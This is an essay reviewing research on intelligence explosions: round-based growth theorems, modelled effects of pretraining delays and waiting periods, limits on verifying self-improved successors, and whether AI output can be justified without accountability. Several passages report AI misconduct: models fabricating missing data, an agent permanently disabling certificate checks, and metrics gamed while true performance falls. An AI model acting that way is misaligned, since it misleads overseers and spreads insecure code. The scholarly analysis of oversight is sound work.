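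The table shows the efficiency returns that each figure would imply if research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year.

| Measure | Yearly improvement | Log points | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, four sources combined | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.7-fold | 1.55 | 1.8 |
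| Zhu, prices adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Zhu, price per completed task | none | 0 | 0 |

Estimates of training efficiency gains vary just as widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cautions against directly comparing gains in algorithms with falling prices for running models, because they measure different things.

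Tadepalli's model requires data on how much compute a leading company's own AI researchers need for a fixed set of research tasks. A company could measure this by giving the same tasks to each new AI model and recording how much compute the model used to reach the same success rate. Running every model on the same chips would remove the effects of hardware and pricing, and the company could report the training compute separately.

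## How the length of each improvement round limits the explosion

In both the growth equation and Tadepalli's model, an improvement is available to every AI researcher as soon as somebody finds it. A real company first has to test the improvement, train a new model that includes it, and decide to deploy that model. This can take months, and until then the research depends on the old model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that this delay determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

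He calls the calendar time for one full round of the loop the "generation time". The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

### Smooth growth and growth in rounds

Most models of an intelligence explosion use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

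Here A is the level of AI on some scale, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly a higher level speeds up further progress. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, it grows exponentially. If p is above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. The growth equation for automated research has this form, with p equal to 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. When λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes six months, the equation makes A infinite after about 46 months.

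Like Solomonoff, Ord takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point. The equation may still describe earlier progress well, but some features of the curve come from the equation rather than from anything about AI.

In this equation, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but in other equations it can stay finite. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, A eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. People and machines benefit a little from having more colleagues, so AI research might follow this pattern if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord accepts that this is a narrow case among smooth equations and that a little duplicated effort would rule it out, but such growth is normal once improvement comes in rounds.

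Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in rounds. Sound from the loudspeaker enters the microphone and comes out louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for an engineer to treat as a smooth curve. Steps in AI research can last months or years, and a smooth curve is then misleading.

Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 1 + 1 = 2, then to 2 + 4 = 6, then to 6 + 36 = 42.

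| Round | Level at the end | Growth during the round | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 1.9 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7-fold | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 17 days |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 8 days |

After two years the level is a 53-digit number. This growth is explosive, but the level stays finite because only eight rounds fit into two years and each adds a finite amount.

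The smooth version of the same rule, with p equal to 2, reaches infinity after three months because every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. If the company split the first three months into ten short rounds, each adding a tenth of the square of the current level, the level would reach 6.1 instead of 2. More and shorter rounds would raise it further, and the smooth equation describes the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity and their length goes to zero.

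### The theorem on finite-time growth

Rounds need not all take the same time. A better system might finish its round sooner, and Ord proves exactly what this would have to achieve. The level grows without limit by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and since each brings a finite gain, the level on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, the level can never rise by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If instead the lengths have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and together raise the level past any finite limit.

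Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit. This happens if the nth round takes 1/n of a year, as it would if the nth generation of chips were only n times as fast as the first. The first million rounds take 14.4 years, but the total has no upper limit because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.

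If the nth round instead takes 1/2ⁿ of a year, each round uses half the time left in that year, so all the rounds fit into one year, just as the ever-faster chip doublings fit into four.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with a system that multiplies its level, A, by 2^A in every round, while the nth round takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years, but it never reaches infinity. A second system gains only 1/n in the nth round, but its rounds are slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 of a year, and it reaches infinity after about 101 years.

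The same example shows that the infinity matters little in practice. After 50 years, the second system has raised its level by only about 69, so the first should worry people far more. Ord makes a similar point about safety, noting that if automation only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### Generation time and doubling time

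Forecasters usually track the doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth in one round)

A loop that doubles its level every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Doubling time is therefore convenient for comparing loops, but it doesn't show the generation time, the length of each round, on which the theorem depends. In the example with squares, the doubling time falls from three months to eight days in five rounds, while the generation time stays at three months. Someone who saw only the doubling times might wrongly expect them to reach zero soon.

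The length of each round affects the calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. Their equation treats improvement as continuous, and with the same values it reaches infinity after 19 months. A rough calculation can keep their values but assume that each generation of AI researchers works unchanged until the next is ready. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about 21 months with one-month rounds, 27 months with three-month rounds, and 36 months with six-month rounds. Longer rounds therefore delay the acceleration considerably, but even six-month rounds do not prevent it.

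Evidence of acceleration also can't establish that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Economists' usual equation would suggest that infinity was close, yet this pattern can continue for ever without reaching infinity. Whether growth is singular depends on every future round, so measurements over a few years are only weak evidence. Ord recommends asking companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

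Whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points each year, but ratings are logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that his test for singular growth gives the same result on either scale, because a quantity grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does.

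Some measures can reach infinity without a remarkable improvement in the system. If a system makes one mistake in ten tasks, then one in a thousand, and then none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite while its success rate rises only to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is such a measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

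### The speed of the whole loop

Under the theorem, speed seems to matter more than capability, because larger gains can never make up for rounds that stay too long. But this means the speed of the whole loop, including experiments, training and decisions as well as chips and thought.

A company's improvement rounds might last 160 days: 30 for thinking and writing code, 30 for experiments, 90 for training, and 10 for checking the new model and approving its use. If its AI researchers thought infinitely fast, a round would still take 130 days. Computers twice as fast would shorten the round to 100 days by halving the time for experiments and training. If cleverer researchers on the old computers needed only a third of the experiments and found a method that halved the training time, a round would take 95 days.

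Faster hardware and greater cognitive capability can therefore both shorten an improvement round, and which one helps more depends on what takes up the time in that round. Either can instead be used to make a larger improvement in each round. For example, a company with faster chips may train a bigger model for the full 90 days, which leaves the length of the round unchanged.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero, because each kind of improvement probably has some minimum time, as chip production does. He therefore describes an explosion in phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. Automation then shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided that each round still raises the level by the same percentage. Growth finally levels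 off as the technology approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the highest possible intelligence, because neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data may have their own limits.

Suppose that every round doubles the level, that the first takes six months, and that each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. After 17 rounds and about 50 months, a round takes one month. If rounds could keep getting shorter, infinitely many more would fit into the next ten months. If no round can take less than a month, the level instead goes from growing a little over fourfold in the first year to growing 4,096-fold a year, which few institutions could cope with.

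### How long the rounds take now

Chan and colleagues write that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. They consider these runs the most important time-consuming step, but they found no direct evidence on how much such steps would slow an explosion.

Most of that time goes on pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text and other data. A company does not have to repeat pretraining for every improvement. It can keep improving the same model through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. It can also improve the "scaffold", the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

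Ord estimates that a round of improvement can take seconds for a better scaffold, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some progress, but its underlying model stays the same.

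Under the theorem, singular growth needs the same loop to be both fast enough and able to keep improving. Suppose a new scaffold improves performance by 10 points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The rounds may take seconds, but together they can never add more than 20 points. Pretraining may have much more room for improvement, but its rounds are long.

Better training methods could shorten the slow loop if the company uses them to finish sooner rather than to train a more capable model. Two methods that each halved the compute needed would cut a 90-day run to about 23 days. Ord expects that runs will eventually stop getting shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either more efficient training or repeated post-training can achieve.

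### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

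The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of adding six weeks to one step of the loop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay sets progress back by less than six weeks, mainly because the model assumes other research and development continues in the meantime. Anthropic's existing systems keep writing code, running experiments and finding better training methods, and pretraining can use all of this work when it starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stock of unused methods an "algorithmic overhang". If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, methods improve by about 24 per cent in six weeks, and a run that would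 have taken 90 days takes about 73. That alone recovers 17 of the 42 lost days.

The company also loses six weeks of help from the new model. How much this slows research depends on how much better that model would have been than the one the company already uses. The company loses about two days of work if the new model would have made research 5 per cent faster, and three weeks if it would have made research 50 per cent faster. The AI Futures estimate is therefore more plausible if models improve in many small steps, through post-training and other updates, than if each pretraining run brings a large jump. One reader of Amodei's announcement also asked whether Anthropic would use the free compute for post-training, in which case the delay might set research back even less.

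Amodei proposed a different measure, an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research.

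| Measure | Modelled delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
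| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates concern different milestones and all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent evidence. Their order of magnitude still makes sense. During a pretraining delay, which affects one round, or a waiting period, which affects every round, researchers carry on with a model that is, as Gould and Bostock put it, "only slightly behind". A cap on compute, by contrast, reduces the amount of research done every day.

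The first two measures differ more sharply under Ord's theorem. If all the rounds together take a finite time, a single six-week delay keeps that time finite. A 14-day wait in every round makes the total time infinite and rules out singular growth, provided that it applies to every improvement, however small. But 26 rounds of 14 days fit into a year, and if each doubled the level, the level would rise about 67-million-fold. A waiting period slows progress much only if it is long compared with the time the rounds would take anyway and the gain in each round stays modest.

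Lifland wants the waiting period to be longer than 90 days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), he and his co-author rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more later, when rounds would otherwise be very short.

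## How a system could show that its successor is better

A waiting period gives a company time to test a new AI model, but this helps only if the tests can distinguish a better model from a worse one. Each round of the loop produces a candidate, and a person or a program has to decide whether it should replace the current system. Growth models usually omit this decision and assume that every round raises the level of AI.

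Suppose an AI researcher proposes 100 changes to a training method. Ten of them would each raise performance by 5 per cent, and the other 90 would each lower it by 2 per cent. A company that adopts all 100 ends up with about a quarter of the original performance, and a faster researcher would only make that loss happen sooner. If the company could identify the ten good changes and adopt only those, performance would rise by 63 per cent.

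*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes this test part of its definition of self-improvement. Under that definition, a system improves itself if it helps to produce a better version of itself or its output, where some evaluator defines "better". The paper describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. Informational change fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, and the models mostly reformulated what they already had. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

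### Four kinds of check

A company can check a change to AI training in several ways, which differ in how reliable they are and how much they cover.

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof that a new routine for multiplying matrices gives the same answers as the old one for every input | Whether the routine is faster on real chips |
| Automatic tests | Tests that interrupt small training runs to see whether new code restarts them correctly | Faults in situations that no test covers |
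| Benchmark scores | A comparison of two models trained on different mixes of data and given the same questions | Abilities outside the benchmark, and gains due to luck |
| Expert judgement | A review of a plan to spend a year's compute on a new kind of model | Mistaken beliefs that the experts share |

A proof covers every possible input, but somebody first has to define exactly what it should prove, and nobody has such a definition of a better AI researcher. Benchmarks can test many more changes, but their scores are noisy. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. Choosing the highest scorer from many candidates makes a misleading score more likely. If a company tested 100 equally good models, each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the highest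 score would on average be about three points too high.

Even a real gain in score can come from speed or from a change in what the system can do. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, illustrates the difference with a program that repairs tiny logical programs. In the largest version, a search that tried every candidate in order found a solution after 1,094 checks on average, while a search that learned from its failures needed about ten. Both could eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks. When allowed to edit only part of the program, either search could solve just 81 of them.

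On a benchmark with a limited number of checks, better search and wider permissions could produce similar gains. The experiment used no neural networks, so it does not show which kind of gain is more common in AI research. But a company that wants to know whether its new model is faster or more capable needs to compare scores under different time limits and permissions.

Chen and colleagues rank automatic checks by reliability, with proof checkers first, followed by running the code, AI judges, and a model's own confidence in its answer. The systems that have improved most tend to use the more reliable checks, though Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. Google's AlphaEvolve, for instance, writes programs that an automatic evaluator can score. It has found faster routines for matrix multiplication and better ways to schedule work in Google's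 data centres, so AI is already making verified improvements to the equipment that AI research uses.

### Who checks the improvements

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of them from 2026 alone. They sorted the work along two axes. The first is what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its answers, tools and memory | 393 |
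| The model, through further training | 340 |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 |
| The process of AI research | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is who validates the improvement. A person may review every change. An automatic check may judge the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers study the second arrangement. Very few study a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, although this case is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion that nobody can stop.

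The survey concludes that humans remain the "verification layer of last resort" for open-ended research judgement. One study it covers had AI agents write research papers. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and data found this result overstated, as did humans who assessed the reviews. In another study, 12 leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and were consistently too optimistic about the proposals' soundness.

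AI companies decide what to publish, so the literature gives an incomplete picture of the most advanced work, and the shortage of papers on fully closed loops may partly reflect secrecy. One person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, so the exact counts matter less than the overall pattern. The evidence that current AI reviewers are unreliable does not depend on those counts. Human review can be slow, however, because waiting for approval can take much of the time in a round, as it did in Luuk's simulations.

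### Why no automatic check is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if proposals can refer to the program that checks them. Under that condition, a company could not replace its human reviewers with a perfect automated checker.

In this setting, the current AI system is a computer program, p, and its proposed successor is another program, q. A very simple score, J, is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The successor is an improvement if J(q) is greater than J(p). A checker, V, examines both programs and must always stop, with V(p, q) = 1 to accept the successor or V(p, q) = 0 to reject it.

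To see why every checker makes a mistake, let p be a program that outputs 0. Now let q be a program that runs the checker on p and q, and then acts as follows:

q outputs 0 if V(p, q) = 1

q outputs 1 if V(p, q) = 0

If the checker accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the checker accepts a false improvement. If the checker rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the checker rejects a real improvement. The program q must refer to its own code, but Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

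The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some possible behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues also show that several obvious remedies fail:

- The checker could search a list of proposals for one improvement instead of judging them all. A proposal can still depend on which one the search picks.
- The checker could use random choices and make a mistake at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could then work through all the possible random choices and take the more common verdict, which would make it a perfect checker.
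- The company could keep the checker secret. This makes a bad proposal harder to construct, but the proposal still exists, and an AI system can learn to predict the checker from its past decisions.

The theorem does not cover a checker that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with a verdict. Moser and colleagues take this exemption as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. The exemption does not show that people make better decisions. Whether a correct verdict justifies a decision that somebody must answer for is a separate question.

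### Limits that restore a guarantee

The theorem no longer applies if the company limits how long each candidate may run, how many candidates it considers, and how long the system may take to generate them. The checker can then run and score every candidate and pick one that beats the current system.

Suppose there are 50 candidates and each may run for an hour. The whole check could take 50 hours, so a candidate that ran it inside itself would exceed its limit and score 0. The proof's trick of running the check inside a candidate therefore fails. Companies already use such limits, so the impossibility result does not apply to most of their tests.

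The restored guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise in every round while true performance falls. In a small example of their construction, the first system can do all ten of its tasks but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one more task but unable to do another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can do only five of the tasks.

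No program in this example tries to deceive the checker. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They do not know how quickly performance could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these tests.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite research in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on an outside measure fell. They also warn that a system that revises its own evaluation criteria can score higher without getting better. Comparing the old and new versions on the same outside test would expose both problems, as long as the test measured the right thing.

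### Trust in a successor

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had earlier used Rice's theorem to reach a related result. According to that theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Jilk treated an agent as a program that chooses each action from the history of its past perceptions and actions, and described good behaviour as a set of acceptable histories. No automatic procedure can therefore determine, for every agent, whether it will always behave well.

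A developer might still prove that one particular agent behaves well, which is easy for an agent that never acts. But the developer would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for a system that learns, the proof would have to cover everything the system might experience. Engineers can verify computer processors partly because the specifications stay stable during the design, whereas developers of general AI systems often change theirs.

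Jilk suggested a less demanding approach, a "governor" that checks each action just before the agent performs it. Developers could verify this small program once and require every successor to use it. The successors would then need the same kinds of input and output as the original, with the same meanings, which would restrict how they could improve. The governor would need protection against tampering. It would check only whether actions were acceptable, so it could not show that a successor was more capable.

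In his later paper on superintelligence, Jilk applied Rice's theorem to the intelligence explosion. An AI system cannot in general show that a new version keeps any of its properties, including its goals. It might find a proof for a particular small change, but it would then need to know that its method of checking proofs was sound, and so on without end. Because it could not be certain, the system would have to either stop improving itself or decide how much risk to accept, as people do when they build AI. Jilk found some comfort in this, because the system would have reason to pause and think before a major change.

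A system can reduce the problem of an endless series of checks by using the same proof checker in every round. The checker can be a short program that many people have inspected. A small doubt remains, but it need not grow with each successor. The harder problem for current AI is stating what a proof should establish, because nobody has an exact specification of how a large neural network ought to behave.

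Even an exact specification would not let a system fully trust its successor. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, within some formal system, that an action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without examining each future action, the agent would have to prove that whatever the formal system proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the formal system can prove this about an action only if it can already prove the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to do its successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

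The obstacle matters much less if the agent accepts strong evidence instead of proof. A person can be confident that a chess program will beat them without predicting its moves, because it has beaten many similar players. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and requires only approximate trust in a successor, based on its behaviour over a limited simulated period. But the successor may behave differently after that period or in situations the simulation left out.

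Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a worse successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 rounds is 63 per cent. Lu therefore limits the total risk of error across the whole series of choices, and recommends fresh comparisons of old and new systems that allow for differences between the test and actual use. To keep the total risk over 100 rounds at 5 per cent, a company would have to cut the risk per round to about 0.05 per cent, which would usually require much larger tests.

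### Whether imperfect checks are enough

An intelligence explosion only requires successors to improve by enough on average, so the checker can make some mistakes. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful checkers in restricted settings.

Suppose the company with 100 proposed changes has a test that accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. The company adopts eight good changes and nine harmful ones, so more than half of the test's approvals are mistakes. Performance still rises by 23 per cent, because each good change raises performance more than each harmful one lowers it.

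This works only if harmful changes do limited damage. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which one mistake persisted. Researchers gave a self-improving agent benchmark tasks that used untrusted security certificates, and the agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. A company can go back to an earlier version only if it notices the fault. Tests good enough to sustain rapid progress may therefore be much too weak to keep the resulting systems safe.

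*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) makes the more general objection that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area brings a loss in another. This is too strong, since a routine that gives the same answers with less time and memory has no obvious drawback. The paper's more serious concern is that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level. This is easy for some tasks, because a weaker system can check a stronger one's proof or time its code. It is much harder when the stronger system recommends a research programme that will take years to assess.

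Testing could also slow the loop without stopping it. Detecting a gain half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many independent test questions or repeated training runs. If improvements get smaller as the easy ones run out, a company must use more of its compute for tests, accept more mistakes, or test several changes together. The growth equation does not separate the burden of testing from the difficulty of finding ideas, but on a fixed stock of chips, testing could take up a large part of each round.

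### Research that no automatic test can judge

Kapoor and colleagues argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks of AI research mostly cover verifiable tasks, so high scores on them are weak evidence that the whole loop is close to automation.

The best evidence for a gap comes from agents that completed the engineering for two research projects but wrote papers that the original researchers rejected. Kirgis and colleagues chose those researchers as judges because peer review is overloaded and often inconsistent, and because people who have already worked on a question can recognise a superficial answer. The survey by Chen and colleagues adds a test of honesty, in which seven leading models faced situations where the only correct response was to admit failure.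 They broke research standards 34 per cent of the time. When data were missing, all seven made some up, though some models disclosed it.

Other results show that agents can manage long tasks that lack neat boundaries. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. This is weaker evidence about research, because research results are harder to check than whether an app has appeared in the store.

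A-Evolve-Training is a stronger counterexample. Over several weeks, the system ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement, choosing changes to the data and methods, launching training runs, and deciding what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, close to the best human entry's 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. The system also detected that candidates were setting records on its internal measure without improving on the outside one, and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. A system that can detect a misleading test needs less human supervision, but this one still had an outside score to compare with, and people had chosen its goal.

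Whether the gap is growing is also uncertain, because two research projects, each tested once, can show a weakness but not a trend. Performance on open-ended research could be improving quickly and still lag behind performance on code. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Chen and colleagues divide the remaining problem into judging a proposed research direction and deciding which questions to consider. Researchers can already measure the first ability by comparing AI judgements with experts'. To measure the second, Chen and colleagues suggest giving systems deliberately outdated or badly chosen goals and recording whether the systems notice. A system could also earn credit for dropping a line of research whose scores were still rising, if later results showed it was right to stop.

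## Whether justification can be separated from accountability

If AI systems learned to judge research directions well, a company could replace its human reviewers with them. But people also review decisions so that someone is accountable for them, and an AI system may be unable to take on that accountability even if it gives excellent reasons. How much of the improvement loop humans could leave to AI therefore depends partly on whether justification, meaning reasons that show a claim or action is right, is enough without accountability.

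### What accountability includes

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to 1085, when William I made the landholders of England give a count of what they owned. The word now mostly describes the reverse, authorities who answer to citizens. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an employer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

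On this definition, accountability requires justification. A company that publishes all its safety tests but answers no questions about them is transparent but not accountable. The dispute is over whether a person or a machine can justify a claim without being accountable for it.

Whether justification can be separated from accountability depends largely on how demanding accountability is. Answerability is a duty to give reasons to someone who has the right to ask for them. Liability is exposure to blame, punishment or a demand for compensation. An engineer whose mistake ruins an expensive training run is answerable if the company can demand an explanation, and liable if it can also cut the engineer's pay.

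Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as answerability and note that it can exist without enforcement, as it often does between states that have no common government. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without sanctions. His model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons use force against the English king if he refused to correct a wrong. Bovens takes a middle position, holding that consequences must be possible but can be as mild as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

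Accountability also differs from moral responsibility. Under strict liability, the law can make a company pay for harm that was not its fault. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) reports a similar view from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do. A person could therefore be accountable for an AI system's decision without having made it or known about it.

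### Reasons that do not depend on who gives them

The case for separating justification from accountability begins with the difference between how a system reached a decision and why the decision is correct. Suppose an AI system recommends that a company stop a training run. Engineers might inspect the system and find that it reacted to a log pattern that often precedes failures. This explains the recommendation but does not show that stopping is right. A second system might report that the model's error rate has risen for three days, that a known bug has this effect, and that a restart would cost less than carrying on. If these statements are true, they justify the decision, even if the first system used none of them. The engineers can check each statement without knowing who or what wrote it.

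One worry is that a system built to produce reasons will also produce them for bad decisions, and that these reasons may persuade people to accept mistakes they would otherwise have questioned. A defender of separation can reply that finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than constructing a good one, and that written reasons give the reader something to check, unlike a bare recommendation. This is a good reply when competent people do the checking, but it is less reassuring if other AI systems do it, because current models are overly optimistic about the soundness of research proposals.

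Machine-checked proofs avoid most of this problem. Lean's proof checker gives the same result whether a proof came from a famous mathematician, an AI model or a random symbol generator, so a reader who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the author.

The checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from the definitions. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean's main mathematics library, for instance, any number divided by zero is zero by convention, so a statement that overlooks this may be provable and yet differ from the theorem its author intended. Even a correct theorem does not settle what anyone should do with it.

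Authorship is a useful test case. Suppose an AI model finds a machine-checked proof, and a mathematics journal must decide whom to name as author. The journal could require a human author, name the company that built the model, or name the model itself.

The proof is equally valid under all three policies, which supports the case for separation. But the policies differ in whom readers can turn to about problems a proof checker cannot detect, such as a formal statement that does not match the theorem in the title, or somebody else's idea presented as new. A human author can respond to a complaint and lose reputation over it, although one who does not understand a long AI-generated proof may have little to say. A company can correct the paper and pay damages. The model might also answer questions, perhaps in more detail than a human could, but any consequences would fall on the company that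 built it.

A mathematician can therefore consistently accept a machine's proof and also want a person or company to answer for the paper.

### The argument that machines cannot give reasons

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) deny that a machine's output can justify anything by itself. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action. A person who says that a wire is pure copper commits to defending this claim, accepting that the wire conducts electricity, and denying that it is aluminium. Other people keep track of these commitments and can criticise anyone who fails to honour them. Brandom calls this practice "giving and asking for reasons".

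Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To assert a claim is to act, and to take responsibility for defending the claim.
2. Only someone whom others can hold morally responsible can take on that responsibility.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
4. A machine therefore cannot assert anything, and its output gives people no reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for it.

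Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the "testimony gap". The name echoes the "responsibility gap", an older worry that nobody may be responsible for the harm an autonomous machine does.

Sparrow and Flenady illustrate the argument with Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something from a light sensor. But the parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot also be green, so it is not making a claim about the object. They think AI output is like the squawk, and that when people seem to rely on a machine, they are really relying on the designer, manufacturer or regulator who vouched for it.

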